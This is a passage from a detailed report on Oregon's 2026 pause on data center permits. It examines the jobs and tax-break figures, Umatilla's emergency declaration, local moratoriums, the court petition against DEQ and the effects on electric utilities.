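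The "thousands" of construction jobs are harder to reconcile with ECOnorthwest's figures. Even if all 3,900 jobs existed at the same time, a loss of 2,000 would be about half of the state's data center construction work. But companies that already have permits can keep building, and Hillsboro alone had at least seven sites under construction or in permitting in July. Amazon may have been counting several years of work, including work at campuses for which it has not yet sought permits.

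Construction jobs on a single building are temporary, as critics often say, but the advisory committee wrote that companies expand their campuses over many years, which keeps construction workers and engineers employed. The unions made the same point about Crook County. This makes the work steadier than the critics suggest, but also dependent on continued expansion. Under the pause, crews can finish buildings that already have permits, but they may have a gap in work if the next building on a campus does not have a permit.

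A few hundred jobs matter much more in Morrow County, where Amazon has most of its planned projects, than in the Portland area. The committee estimated that data centers account for about 15% of the county's total employment.

### What each job costs in Washington County

Opponents of the tax breaks often divide their value by the number of permanent jobs, usually in Washington County, which includes Hillsboro. The lawsuit alleges that the data center industry will receive $84 million in tax breaks in 2026. Eleven major operators receiving tax breaks in the county reported 284 jobs for the 2025–26 tax year, according to *Data Centers* (2026), an article by Tualatin Riverkeepers, a local environmental group. That works out to about $296,000 a job. Tualatin Riverkeepers used $85 million and got nearly $300,000.

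The result is a yearly cost, so a job that lasted five years under the same exemption would cost almost $1.5 million in forgone tax. The cost per job can be higher at individual sites. A TikTok data center in Hillsboro is saving $5.6 million in tax this year and employs 11 local workers, according to Action Network's campaign page *Share Your Priorities for Data Centers in Oregon* (2026). That comes to about $509,000 per worker.

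The calculation leaves out construction, indirect and induced jobs, as Tualatin Riverkeepers acknowledged. Including them changes the answer a great deal. The group put property tax breaks for data centers across Oregon at more than $450 million, which can be set against ECOnorthwest's statewide job estimates:

| Area and jobs counted | Tax breaks | Jobs | Tax breaks per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington County, reported permanent jobs | $84 million | 284 | $296,000 |
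| Oregon, direct operating jobs | $450 million | 2,630 | $171,000 |
| Oregon, direct, indirect and induced jobs | $450 million | 10,400 | $43,000 |

The statewide results are approximate, because ECOnorthwest's model may include data centers that receive no tax breaks. They also favor the industry in one respect, because taxes that reached schools and local governments would support jobs too, including teachers' jobs and jobs at the businesses where teachers spend their pay. A fair comparison would count the indirect effects of both uses of the money.

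The calculation does not subtract the fees that companies pay in return for their exemptions. Tualatin Riverkeepers argued that these fees are small, because the school support fee is less than half of what schools would normally receive and companies pay it only in the last two years of a five-year exemption. The group also objected that the jobs have to pay only 102% to 125% of the minimum wage to qualify. ECOnorthwest's income figures suggest that actual pay is usually far higher than this legal minimum.

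Neither Amazon nor the Data Center Coalition appears to have responded directly to the $300,000 figure. They defend data centers by citing benefits the figure leaves out, such as construction work, investment and tax revenue. The advisory committee also noted that many communities had secured money from data center projects for roads, water systems, schools, hospitals and emergency services.

The largest uncertainty is what companies would have done without the tax breaks. If they would have built in Hillsboro anyway, for its fiber-optic links and cheap power, the public gave up $84 million in a year for jobs it would already have had. If they would have gone to another state, Oregon would not have gained the 284 jobs, and most of the $84 million would not have been there to collect.

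## Cities and counties on lost revenue and local control

Oregon's local governments disagree about the permit pause. In eastern and central Oregon, where companies have built many of the state's largest data centers, officials fear losing revenue and say the pause caught them by surprise. The city of Umatilla declared an emergency over it on 20 October. Hillsboro, which has more data centers than any other Oregon city, stopped accepting new applications in July and supports slower growth and tighter rules. Several other cities and counties have adopted or considered local moratoriums, in at least one case before any company had applied to build.

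### How data centers pay local governments

Oregon counties collect property tax on land, buildings and business equipment, then divide it among the county, cities, schools and special districts such as fire districts. A data center's owner would normally owe a lot, but a new data center in an enterprise zone is exempt from most of that tax, usually for five years, according to Daily Tidings' *Oregon Data Centers Race for Tax Breaks as Hillsboro Applications Surge*. A company can extend the period by expanding or installing new equipment. Since data centers replace their servers every few years, part of a site can stay exempt long after it opens.

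Local governments create the zones but have limited control over which companies benefit. Hillsboro's council set up the city's zone with other local taxing districts, and the state gave final approval. According to the City of Hillsboro, city staff must approve every application that meets the rules in force when the company files it. OPB (2026) reported that the plaintiffs suing over Hillsboro's exemptions complain that companies get them "without oversight from elected officials." The city's explanation partly supports that complaint, although elected councilors set the policies that staff apply.

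Rural governments can also negotiate longer tax exemptions with individual companies. The City of Umatilla (2022), which described its partnership with Amazon as more than a decade old, had one such agreement with the company on its council agenda for 4 October 2022. The agreement was for PDX 194, a data center whose draft air permit DEQ opened for comment in April 2024. A city can therefore settle a project's tax terms, and start planning around the money, a year or more before DEQ decides on the air permit.

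The Strategic Investment Program is a separate arrangement for very large projects. The company pays tax on part of the investment's value. The rest is exempt, and in return the company makes payments agreed with local governments.

Between them, these arrangements and a city's ordinary charges give local governments four kinds of benefit from a new data center:

| Benefit | What the company provides | Effect of a delay |
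|---|---|---|
| Negotiated payments | Money promised in return for a tax exemption | The payments start later |
| Property tax | Tax on anything not exempt, and on more of the site as exemptions end | Most of the loss comes years later |
| Utility income | Charges for water and sewer service; in many cities, also a fee based on the electric utility's local sales | The income starts later |
| Infrastructure | Water lines, roads and other works that the company builds or pays for | The city waits, or pays for the works itself |

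Local governments keep their income from data centers that are already running. What they stand to lose is the growth they were expecting.

Some local critics think the communities made a bad bargain in the first place. Jim Doherty, a Republican rancher and former Morrow County commissioner, dismissed Amazon's community investments in a September interview with Sierra, saying that a company that pays "10 cents on the dollar" in tax and donates another 10 cents is not being philanthropic. On those terms, a data center that would normally owe $10 million in tax would pay $1 million and donate $1 million, leaving local services $8 million short.

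Doherty compared Amazon's payments with full taxation. Local officials who want more data centers tend to compare them with the revenue from an empty site, which is close to nothing. That comparison is the right one for judging the permit pause if the company would not build without the exemption. It is less convincing if the company would have come anyway, because then the local government gave up the money by granting the exemption, long before Kotek wrote to DEQ.

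### The legislature's pause on tax breaks

When the permit pause began, local governments were already facing House Bill 4084, which temporarily bars new data centers from enterprise zone tax breaks. The legislature passed the bill in March 2026, and it took effect in early June.

The pause on applications for the tax breaks will probably last longer than the one year given in news reports. It ends 90 days after the legislature finishes its 2027 session, according to DWT's *New Oregon Law Impacts Data Center Development Statewide* (2026), a law firm's guide to the bill. If lawmakers finish in late June, companies could apply again in late September, nearly three months after DEQ is due to resume issuing permits.

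The law lets data centers keep any exemption that officials approved before it took effect, even if the project is still in planning or construction. A company planning a very large data center can still seek a partial exemption through the Strategic Investment Program.

Alexandra Ring, a lobbyist for the League of Oregon Cities, told legislators that this measure would have "a disparate impact on communities east of the Cascades," naming Prineville, Hermiston and Redmond. She said those cities had used enterprise zones and data centers to bring in hundreds of living-wage jobs. Senator McLane, who represents several eastern Oregon counties, said people in Washington County might see data centers as a nuisance, but people in Crook, Morrow and Umatilla counties did not, KTVZ reported.

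The tax law makes it harder to tell how much revenue local governments are losing to the permit pause. A project with an approved exemption is waiting only for its DEQ permit. A company without an exemption might have delayed its plans until the tax breaks returned, even if DEQ had kept issuing permits. But if that company was willing to build anyway, local governments lose more from the pause than they would on an exempt project, because the company would have paid full property tax from the start.

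### Umatilla's emergency declaration

Umatilla's city council declared a state of emergency to keep data center development going. Six weeks earlier, at a rally outside the Capitol on 8 September, protesters had shouted for Kotek to declare one to stop data centers, News From The States reported.

The council voted on Tuesday 20 October to declare the emergency "due to the threat of widespread financial loss." In a report to the council, City Manager Dave Stockdale argued that the city should be free to act before companies dropped their investments, people lost jobs or essential services suffered. Udinmwen reported that Stockdale insisted the city was not considering bankruptcy.

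Councilors hoped the city's emergency declaration would help persuade Kotek to reverse the pause, rally other communities with data centers and prepare for legal action, OPB reported. Such a declaration cannot make DEQ issue a permit. The city and Umatilla County petitioned a court in November.

#### What the city could lose

The city estimated the payments at risk at about $2.5 million a year. Megaw (2026), in *Eastern Oregon City Warns Data Center Freeze Could Cost Homeowners Tax Relief*, described several other possible losses:

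- Developers might cancel about $12 million of improvements to the water system.
- Homeowners might have to wait for property tax relief that the city expects developers to help fund.
- The city might have to delay plans for parks, streets and other public services.
- The county and the local school, fire protection and hospital districts might receive expected revenue late.

Megaw said the declaration did not mean the city faced an immediate budget shortfall. The article did not give the city's total budget, so it does not show what share of spending is at risk. But $2.5 million a year is a large amount for a city that had about 7,400 residents at the 2020 census, or about $340 per resident.

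How much of that the city loses depends on how long the projects are delayed. If the payments began nine months late, the city would lose about $1.9 million. The city warned that the effects could last two years or longer, which would raise the loss to $5 million or more. The longer estimate was a forecast, since Stockdale's report and the council's vote came 11 days into the pause. It assumes that a pause of less than nine months would delay projects by much more than that, which could happen if a developer lost its place in a contractor's schedule or had to renegotiate a contract.

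The $12 million water works are a one-time benefit worth nearly five years of the payments. The city will have to find that money elsewhere if it needs the works for existing homes and businesses, but if they are mainly meant to supply the new data centers, it could do without them for as long as the data centers are on hold.

Megaw reported that Umatilla had four data center projects. One was about two-thirds of the way through permitting, another was halfway, and the other two were still under contract. DEQ keeps working on applications until public comment. A project halfway through permitting might not have reached public comment until well into 2027, so the pause could delay it by only a few months. The project two-thirds of the way through is likely to lose more time.

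#### The police station and homeowners' taxes

The homeowner tax relief is linked to a new police station. In September 2025 the council asked voters to approve a $19.8 million bond, which they later did. City of Umatilla's *City Council Refers Police Station Bond Measure to November 2025 Ballot* (2025) estimated that the tax would average 27 cents per $1,000 of assessed value and that data centers would cover 93.5% of the project's cost. If the station costs the full $19.8 million, local taxpayers would pay about $1.3 million.

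A tax of 27 cents per $1,000 comes to $54 a year for a home assessed at $200,000. If the city's estimate already included the data centers' money, paying for the station without it would require a rate about 15 times as high, or roughly $830 a year for the same home. If the estimate did not include that money, homeowners could lose at most about $50 a year in tax relief.

The higher figure is a worst case. The city described the contributors in 2025 as operating data centers, which the permit pause leaves open. The relief is at risk only to the extent that it depends on unbuilt projects or on payments that companies agreed to make when they expand.

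#### Residents at the meeting

Few people attended the Umatilla city council meeting on 20 October. Two raised concerns about data centers, and a third supported the declaration. Mary Cahill, a resident, wondered whether the city relied too much on the industry's money and said she was concerned about "how much money we've been spending." City staff replied, in effect, that data centers brought in money and did not cost the city any.

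Both could be right, because a data center can more than pay for the services it uses and still encourage a city to make commitments that depend on the next one. The declaration gives Cahill's worry some support, since it links a police station, parks and streets to projects that still lack state permits. In a statewide poll commissioned by OPB, nearly two-thirds of likely voters favored a temporary ban, but neither that poll nor the three speakers can show what most Umatilla residents think.

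### Other governments in eastern and central Oregon

Local officials had not expected Kotek's actions to affect their projects. In September, after she called for a statewide moratorium and issued the state-land order, Morrow County officials told Sierra that neither announcement was likely to slow construction planned near Boardman. Even Doherty, who had traveled to Salem to speak at the rally, doubted that the state-land order would have any effect there.

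They were right about the state-land order, but the permit pause came a month later. David Sykes, who chairs the Morrow County commission, wanted counties to decide about private land, but Kotek could use DEQ's permits to stop projects the county had already approved.

**Morrow County.** In September, Sykes declined to say whether he supported more data centers, but he later said they could continue if companies went through the proper channels. County officials have since been more openly supportive, joining Amazon at its promotional event in Boardman on 5 November. PDX 154, the campus that may now be waiting for an air permit, is several miles outside Boardman, so the county has more at stake in it than the city does.

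When Hermiston's city council annexed 800 acres in 2025, it gave the land a "hyperscale data center" designation to attract a large company such as Amazon, although no company was attached to the site. Councilor Roy Barrón said then that it was important to "make the accommodations to create jobs," Sierra reported. The pause makes the land harder to market until July, but Hermiston has no known project there to lose.

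Officials in central Oregon were among those who told OPB in October that they felt blindsided and worried about revenue. Prineville, in Crook County, may be less exposed than Umatilla because its data centers are older. Meta built its first one there in 2010 and now has 11 buildings. Some of the early tax breaks are expiring, and local leaders said in the summer that this put them in a good position to demand more from the next company (Franke, 2026, *Prineville Wants More Out of Its Next Data Center Deal*). Property that comes onto the tax rolls will bring in money during the pause, but the city will have to wait longer to find out whether a new company accepts its terms.

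The Dalles does not appear to have responded publicly to the permit pause, although Google's data centers have made the company a major presence in the Columbia River Gorge, according to KLCC. A data center expansion in The Dalles could involve the city directly, because some data centers use its sewers and the pause also covers changes to municipal wastewater permits.

Kotek's office defended the pause by saying that Oregonians expect "thoughtful, responsible decisions about data center development" and that the paused permits fall within DEQ's administrative authority. This only partly answers the objection about local control. Local governments that opposed data centers could already refuse them or adopt a moratorium, as Kotek had encouraged them to do in August, so the pause mainly takes a choice away from governments that want data centers. The best argument for taking away that choice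 is that a county receives the payments from a data center while its neighbors may share the air pollution and the demand on the power grid.

### Hillsboro's local moratorium

Hillsboro's council voted unanimously on 27 July to stop accepting land-use applications for new or expanded data centers for 120 days. Hillsboro was the first Oregon city to do so, although some others already banned data centers through their zoning codes. Opposition had grown in the spring, when residents learned that companies had secured decades of tax breaks. Bartholomew reported that most residents who spoke at the meeting supported the moratorium.

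The Washington County Chamber of Commerce and the Westside Economic Alliance, another business group, opposed it along with the construction unions. Jen Little of the chamber argued that the city should first consult the people affected and let Kotek's Data Center Advisory Committee finish its work. Amazon later complained about a similar lack of consultation before the permit pause.

The moratorium applies to a data center only if it is the "primary use" of a site. City of Hillsboro's *Land Use Moratorium Enacted on Data Centers & BESS Facilities* (2026) sets out three tests, and a project that meets any of them is covered:

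- The data center takes up more than 20% of the floor area of the site's buildings.
- It accounts for more than 20% of the original construction value.
- It uses more than 20%, or more than 20 megawatts, of the site's electrical capacity.

A company can therefore still build an office or factory with a small server room. The third test prevents the company from describing a data center that uses a lot of power as a minor part of a larger building.

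The council also included large battery storage sites, which the state's permit pause does not appear to cover. The utility Portland General Electric and clean energy advocates asked the city to leave them out. Adam Capage of the advocacy group Renewable Northwest said batteries supported reliable and affordable electricity in Hillsboro. Councilors Cristian Salgado and Rob Harris acknowledged that batteries differ from data centers but wanted time to study the effects of both.

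Hillsboro used the 120 days to start rewriting its rules in two phases. The first, in the fall, covered definitions and where the facilities could go, according to the City of Hillsboro's *Data & Energy Storage in Hillsboro* (2026). The council unanimously approved new zoning rules in October. The second phase will cover building standards and environmental requirements, and the city has commissioned studies of data centers' economic and environmental effects to inform it.

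That work was unfinished as the moratorium approached its end on 24 November. Focal News' *Hillsboro Weighs Extending Data Center Moratorium as City Drafts Environmental Rules* (2026) reported that the council was due to vote a week earlier on extending it until late May 2027. The result is unclear. If the council did not extend the moratorium, companies can again apply for land-use approval under the October zoning rules, but they still cannot get new DEQ permits before July.

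An extension would still matter because it would keep companies from filing before Hillsboro has its environmental rules in place. The permit pause also affects projects that Hillsboro exempted because their developers had already applied for land-use approval. Any of those projects that lacked a pollution permit in October would now have to wait.

### State rules on local moratoriums

An Oregon city or county must give 45 days' notice of a public hearing and vote before it considers a moratorium, according to Daily Tidings' *Washington County Will Not Pause New Data Center Projects for Now*. The moratorium can last 120 days, and the local government can then extend it. Bartholomew reported in July that Hillsboro could add another 120 days, but City of Hillsboro's *Data Centers in Hillsboro* (2026) later gave the limit as six months, which matches the late May date in the proposed extension.

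The notice requirement gives the public time to respond, but it also gives companies six weeks to file applications before the moratorium starts. Published accounts do not explain how Hillsboro's one-day notice in July fits this rule.

Kotek's permit pause took effect faster than a local moratorium could have, and it will last longer than a local moratorium's initial term. A city that wanted to stop applications on 9 October would have had to announce its plans in August, and its first moratorium would have ended in early February. Kotek and the cities have different legal powers, so the limits on cities do not by themselves prove that she exceeded hers. But those limits help explain why local officials who are used to notices and hearings objected to learning about the pause after it had begun.

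### Moratoriums elsewhere

Other local governments have responded in different ways, and some of their measures have little or no immediate effect on construction:

| Place | Action | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Salem | The council voted unanimously in the summer to begin adopting a moratorium | Followed the dispute over the $5 billion data center |
| Woodburn | The council adopted a 120-day moratorium on 14 September | Due to end around mid-January 2027 unless extended |
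| Hood River | The council renewed an April resolution in November | Largely symbolic |
| Clackamas County | Commissioners planned an August vote on a moratorium | Outcome unclear |
| Washington County | Commissioners declined to adopt a formal moratorium | They may reconsider |
| North Plains | The council voted unanimously to start work on a permanent ban | Requires hearings and changes to the land-use code |

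Woodburn passed a moratorium on new data centers because it might not have enough water for a large one, according to OPB's *Woodburn council passes moratorium on new data centers* (2026). The city has stopped accepting new data center applications and reviewing and approving data center permits, but other industrial projects can continue, according to the City of Woodburn's *Woodburn Declares A 120-Day Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

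Hood River's resolution was due to expire at the end of the year. Walker's *Data center pause renewed by Hood River City Council* describes it as mainly a statement of the council's concerns about large data centers. Clackamas County had received no land-use applications for data centers when its commissioners discussed a moratorium in early August, according to OPB's *Clackamas County to consider data center moratorium* (2026). Neither place had a known project to stop, so the purpose was to prepare for a proposal or take a public position.

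Washington County's commissioners agreed to draft a resolution acknowledging public concern and called the result "a de facto moratorium," Daily Tidings reported. Beaverton and Tigard, two cities in the county, also stopped short of a formal moratorium. Beaverton passed a resolution supporting a ban, and Tigard told its staff to stand down. A developer probably could not have built a large data center in either city anyway.

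Umatilla is trying to protect its data center growth, but the council in North Plains, a small city near Hillsboro, wants to keep data centers out permanently, even after the state's permit pause ends. North Plains had considered setting aside 100 acres for data centers to increase its tax revenue, but dropped the idea after residents strongly opposed a major expansion of the city's growth boundary, Megaw reported.

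## The court petition by the city of Umatilla and Umatilla County

On 11 November 2026 the city of Umatilla and Umatilla County asked a state circuit court to order DEQ to resume processing data center permits. They argue that Kotek exceeded her authority by stopping a whole class of applications without changing DEQ's rules. Kotek's office says the pause is within DEQ's administrative authority. The state does not appear to have filed an answer by early December, and no hearing or ruling had been reported by then. The outcome may depend largely on whether holding an application until July counts as refusing to decide it.

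### What the city and county asked for

The city had declared its emergency three weeks earlier, partly to prepare for legal action. Umatilla County's commissioners had also voted unanimously to seek legal guidance on Kotek's directive, Megaw reported. The county's position is awkward because its commission chair, Dan Dorran, sits on the Data Center Advisory Committee, whose recommendations Kotek wanted time to consider.

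The city and county want a judge to order DEQ to resume processing applications. OPB's account of the petition does not mention any request for the judge to grant a particular permit. It is unclear which county's court has the case, which statute the petitioners cited, and whether they named Kotek or DEQ director Leah Feldon as well as the department.

The petition is most likely based on Oregon's Administrative Procedures Act, which governs how state agencies make decisions and how people can challenge them. An older version of the act, quoted in the Oregon Court of Appeals' *Wyers v. Dressler* (1979), let petitioners file in Marion County, which includes Salem, or in their home county. If that rule still applies, the case is in Salem or in Pendleton, the Umatilla County seat. A judge would decide it without a jury.

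### How an Oregon court can order an agency to act

ORS 183.490, a section of the act, allows a court to compel an agency to act if it has "unlawfully refused to act or make a decision" or has unreasonably delayed doing so, according to Justia's *Section 183.490* (2015).

Courts have used this power to order specific actions that a law required. Before *Lewis v. Beyer* reached the Oregon Court of Appeals, the plaintiffs had won a case to make the Public Utility Commission order four utilities to set up "automatic adjustment clauses" under a 2005 law. The state later won an appeal over attorney fees.

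A judge has less power when the complaint is only that an agency is slow. According to the case notes in Public.Law's *ORS 183.490*, the Court of Appeals held in a 1976 case against the Environmental Quality Commission, which adopts DEQ's rules, that a circuit court could only tell the agency to move faster. So even if the city and county win, DEQ could probably still refuse permits or ask companies to change their applications.

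Petitioners must also choose the right legal procedure. In a case about fecal bacteria in the Tillamook Bay watershed, the Oregon Court of Appeals (2024) revived a claim that the petitioner, Hayes, had brought under ORS 183.490, alleging that a state department had unlawfully failed to adopt a cleanup plan as a rule. But the court held that Hayes could not also seek a declaratory judgment, a ruling on the parties' legal rights, because the Administrative Procedures Act was the only way to bring that dispute to court. The city and county could lose part of their case for the same reason, even if their argument about Kotek's powers is strong.

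Another section, ORS 183.484, lets people challenge an agency's order within 60 days after it is served. A judge can set the order aside, return the matter to the agency or order any action the law requires, according to FlawFinder's *Oregon Revised Statutes Chapter 183 § 183.486*. For example, the July *Petition for Judicial Review* (2026) by Food & Water Watch and its fellow petitioners challenges a water pollution permit that DEQ and the state agriculture department issued in May for large livestock operations. The judge in that case has a finished permit to review, while the complaint in Umatilla is that DEQ will not finish one.

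State lawyers have argued that ORS 183.490 covers only inaction. In a dispute over state leases that reached the Oregon Court of Appeals (1997), the Division of State Lands said that anyone objecting to an unlawful action had to challenge it within 60 days. DEQ could similarly argue that the pause is an action, but the city and county filed within that deadline, 33 days after Kotek's letter. DEQ might do better to argue that a governor's letter to an agency head is not a final order that a court can review.

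### The argument about DEQ's rules

OPB's account of the petition sets out an argument with four steps:

1. DEQ's rules require it to consider permit applications on their merits.
2. Kotek did not amend, suspend or repeal any of those rules when she ordered the pause.
3. The rules therefore still apply, and DEQ must keep considering applications.
4. DEQ is instead carrying out a "categorical suspension" of data center permits, so a judge should order it to start processing them again.

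The second step looks sound, since neither OPB nor The Corvallis Advocate reported any change to DEQ's rules.

The third step is more open to dispute, because a duty to judge an application on its merits does not necessarily include a deadline. The state can say that the rules are intact and that DEQ will apply them to every company in July. The city and county can reply that an agency is not carrying out a duty if it suspends it for nine months. Otherwise, a governor could stop any kind of permit indefinitely by renewing the pause.

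The petitioners could also argue that the pause is a rule that the state adopted improperly. Under the Administrative Procedures Act, a rule can be any agency directive that applies generally and sets policy. Internal instructions are exempt only if they do not substantially affect the public's interests. The pause covers every new or expanding data center in Oregon, so it is hard to describe as purely internal. An agency normally has to give notice and allow comments before it adopts a rule, and DEQ did neither.

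However, this argument might mean the case is in the wrong court, because a direct challenge to a rule's validity goes to the Court of Appeals, not a circuit court.

### The governor's authority over DEQ

DEQ declined to comment on the petition. In October, before the case began, Kotek's office told OPB that the governor had directed DEQ to pause the permits "within the agency's administrative authority."

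That defense relies on DEQ's own powers, not on any special power of the governor. Kotek's part in the decision may not matter much if DEQ could lawfully have paused the permits on its own. But if DEQ had a duty to keep deciding applications, a letter from the governor could not remove it.

Oregon's constitution gives the governor the state's chief executive power and requires the governor to see that the laws are faithfully executed. The state can cite these provisions to defend Kotek's supervision of DEQ, including its priorities and the timing of its work. But the city and county can cite the duty to execute the laws if the law requires DEQ to decide on permits.

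Kotek has often given DEQ instructions. In a late 2025 report, DEQ described three recent executive orders on clean energy, climate resilience and greenhouse gas emissions that involved the department and sometimes the Environmental Quality Commission. Those orders show that a governor can influence DEQ's work in practice. They are weaker evidence that a governor can order the permit pause, because giving an agency new goals differs from telling it to withhold decisions on applications.

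A case involving the Port of Morrow is more useful to the petitioners. The port disposes of wastewater by spreading it on farmland, and DEQ had restricted this in winter, according to OPB's *Oregon port temporarily allowed to apply wastewater to fields* (2025). In January 2025 Kotek declared a state of emergency that made an exception to the port's permit for certain fields in the Lower Umatilla Basin. *Governor Kotek Declares State of Emergency Due to Risk of Economic Shutdown*, from the Oregon Governor's Office, gave the danger to the local economy as the reason.

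Oregon law lets a governor suspend agency rules during a declared emergency if following them would hinder the response. The city and county could point out that Kotek used a formal declaration to relax DEQ's requirements for the port, but only a letter to stop data center permits. The comparison has limits, because the port wanted to do something that its existing permit restricted, while the data center companies are still waiting for permits and the state says it is only making them wait longer.

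Kotek's earlier statements that she could not impose a statewide moratorium also help the petitioners, though probably more in politics than in court, because a judge has to decide what the law allows, not whether Kotek described her powers consistently. Her lawyers can also argue that a pause on permits is narrower than a ban on construction.

### Permit deadlines

The petitioners would have a much simpler case if DEQ had missed a legal deadline. OPB's account of the petition does not mention one, and the main federal deadlines probably do not apply.

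For a major source of pollution, the Clean Air Act generally gives a state 18 months to decide on an operating permit and one year to decide on a construction permit. But the 100-ton limit on data centers in Oregon keeps them out of the federal operating permit program for major sources, according to Oregon DEQ (2026). Even if the deadlines applied, a company that filed a complete application in September 2026 would not be entitled to a construction permit decision until September 2027, two months after the pause is due to end.

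The Clean Water Act does not set a similar deadline for a state to decide on a new discharge permit. Renewals are less urgent because Oregon law keeps an existing permit in force while the agency considers a renewal application filed on time. The city of Umatilla should therefore be able to keep running its treatment plant during the pause, but it might not get the permit changes it needs to serve another data center.

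Without a deadline, a judge would have to decide whether the delay is reasonable. The pause has an end date and DEQ's reviews can be lengthy, which favors the state. The reason for the delay favors the city and county, because DEQ is waiting for possible policy changes rather than for missing information or more staff.

### Whether DEQ has refused to decide

DEQ has continued to work on drafts up to the public comment stage. This weakens part of the petition, because the department has not refused to process every application. The city knew this before it went to court. Megaw reported on 1 November that City Manager Dave Stockdale had already described the practice.

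The state still has to explain why DEQ can decline to finish the process. ORS 183.490 covers a refusal to "make a decision" as well as a refusal to act. A company cannot build with only a draft permit, so for an application that has reached public comment, the pause is hard to distinguish from a refusal to decide until July.

The clearest example, Amazon's proposed data center near Boardman, is in Morrow County, which is not a petitioner. If DEQ is still drafting permits for the two Umatilla projects that were partway through permitting in the autumn, the state could argue that the case is premature because the pause has not yet delayed a decision on either project.

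The city may have a stronger complaint about its own wastewater permit, because Kotek's instruction on local governments' permits, as OPB described it, applied to requests whether or not they had reached public comment. If the city has a permit request pending and DEQ has stopped work on it, the city could show a refusal without relying on a company's application. It is unclear whether the city has made a request.

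### Whether the city and county can bring the case

The petitioners also need standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the dispute to bring it to court. LegalFix's *OR Rev Stat § 183.484* (2019) requires anyone challenging an agency order to explain how the order has left them "adversely affected or aggrieved."

Data center companies apply for the air permits, so the city and county have to show that delaying someone else's application harms them. They can point to delayed tax payments and infrastructure, including $2.5 million a year that the city expected to lose. The state could respond that those losses depend on private companies, which might postpone or cancel their projects for other reasons. This argument is weaker for a project with a signed agreement and payment schedule than for one still under negotiation.

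The city may have another basis for standing because it appears to hold a DEQ water permit. Oregon DEQ's *Warning Letter with Opportunity to Correct* (January 2026), sent to Umatilla's public works director about construction at a local development, cites a federal discharge permit. Data centers also use Umatilla's sewers, as Kucinski noted, so the pause could restrict how the city uses its own treatment plant.

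The county's standing looks weaker if it relies only on future investment. A company with an application on hold, such as Amazon, could show direct harm more easily than either government, but no data center company is known to have joined the case.

### The $1.2 billion in investment

The city and county told the court that the pause endangered more than $1.2 billion in "additional private investment" that was "actively being negotiated." The word "additional" suggests that the figure excludes projects already in the permit process. OPB's account does not list the projects or explain how the petitioners reached the total.

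The petition's estimate of $1.2 billion is plausible for one large data center campus. That amount would pay for about 100 to 150 megawatts at the cost per megawatt that Johnson Economics estimated for Amazon's possible 1-gigawatt campus near Boardman. Sabey Data Centers (2025) announced a Umatilla campus of 700,000 square feet with a capacity of more than 100 megawatts. Nothing connects Sabey's project to the petition's estimate, and the company had bought its 60-acre site by September 2025.

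The estimate also does not show how much residents would gain. A data center company may spend much of its investment on servers and other equipment made elsewhere, and local governments may exempt much of the property from tax. Both petitioners have signed non-disclosure agreements with Amazon. If Amazon is one of the companies in the negotiations, those agreements could limit what the petitioners reveal publicly unless the court orders them to produce evidence.

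The city and county do not need to prove the whole $1.2 billion loss to have standing, since a much smaller loss could be enough. Their evidence of the loss would matter more if they asked the judge to suspend the pause before ruling on the case, because the judge would then have to consider how much harm they might suffer while waiting.

### The case in early December

OPB reported on 18 November that the city and county were preparing to go to court. Neither Morrow County, where officials have openly supported Amazon's expansion, nor any other local government was known to have joined them by early December. If the 60-day period for challenging Kotek's letter as an order began when she sent it, the deadline was 8 December.

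Delay helps the state because the petitioners filed less than eight months before the pause was due to end on 1 July 2027, and a ruling followed by an appeal could take longer than that. An early temporary order would help the city and county much more than a final victory in the summer, but it is unclear whether they have asked for one.

If the state lost, it might also be able to replace the pause with a temporary rule. The Environmental Quality Commission can adopt one without the usual notice if it finds that waiting would seriously harm the public interest. A temporary rule can last up to 180 days, so one adopted in early January could remain in force until about 1 July. The commission would still need legal authority to stop the permits, and the city and county could challenge the new rule.

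## Electric utilities and their customers

None of the four utilities that serve Oregon's main data center areas is known to have commented publicly on the permit pause, and neither is the Oregon Citizens' Utility Board (CUB), a nonprofit watchdog for utility customers. The pause still affects them, because utilities buy power and build lines well ahead of demand, which may now arrive late. The POWER Act, a 2025 state law, puts much of the risk of such delays on data center companies, but it does not cover the cooperative that serves the Lower Umatilla Basin, where Amazon's stalled Boardman project is.

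### Who supplies the data centers

Relatively cheap electricity has helped draw data centers to Oregon for more than 20 years, The Corvallis Advocate noted. The supplier depends on the location:

| Utility | Main data center area | Owner | Covered by the POWER Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland General Electric (PGE) | Hillsboro | Investors | Yes |
| Pacific Power | Prineville | Investors | Yes |
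| Umatilla Electric Cooperative | Lower Umatilla Basin | Its customers | No |
| Northern Wasco County People's Utility District | The Dalles | The public | No |

The Oregon Public Utility Commission (PUC) sets rates for the investor-owned companies. Elected boards set rates for the cooperative and the utility district.

The research site Cleanview counted 93 operating data centers in Oregon, using a combined 5,098 megawatts, and another 32 planned, according to *Will data centers be Oregon's big political issue this fall?* (Stapilus, 2026). That figure is probably the most the operating sites could draw, not their usual demand, because it is not far below the combined capacity of their backup generators, which companies buy to carry a full load.

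PGE's data center customers drew an average of 50 megawatts in early 2020 and more than 300 by mid-2025, according to *Portland General Electric Proposes 29% Data Center Rate Hike, Cuts Other Rates*. That is about as much as 240,000 households use, and PGE serves 858,000 homes. The increase works out to roughly 38% a year. The PUC told legislators that data center growth had been about 36% a year since 2021 and forecast about 14% a year through 2030, according to the Oregon Governor's Office's *Oregon's POWER Act Delivers Lower Rates for Oregon Families and Businesses*. It is unclear what share of their power the other three utilities sell to data centers.

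PGE's latest results cannot show any effect of the pause because they cover a quarter that ended nine days before Kotek wrote to DEQ. On 29 October, Portland General Electric (2026) reported that industrial demand had grown 9% in a year, driven by high-tech companies and data centers. In July, Portland General Electric (2026) reported growth of 11% for the previous quarter. Demand can keep rising during the pause as companies fill buildings that already have permits.

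### What a nine-month delay does to a utility

A utility forecasts how much power its customers will need, then arranges the supply and the wires to deliver it. In October 2025 PGE told investors to expect overall load growth of 3%, presumably per year, through the end of the decade, according to StatementDog's transcript of the call, *Portland General Electric Co (POR) 2025 Q3*. If demand from PGE's data centers grows by 14% a year, nine months of growth would add about 10%, or roughly 30 megawatts, to the mid-2025 figure. The pause would delay only part of that growth.

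A smaller utility's demand forecast could be further off. A cooperative that had planned for a new hyperscale site in 2027 might have to cut its forecast for that year by 100 megawatts or more.

The utility may already have bought the power. It can resell what it does not need, at a gain or a loss depending on the market. A contract for 50 megawatts around the clock, for example, would come to about 330,000 megawatt-hours over nine months. The utility would lose $3.3 million if it resold all of that at $10 per megawatt-hour below the contract price, or gain the same amount at $10 above.

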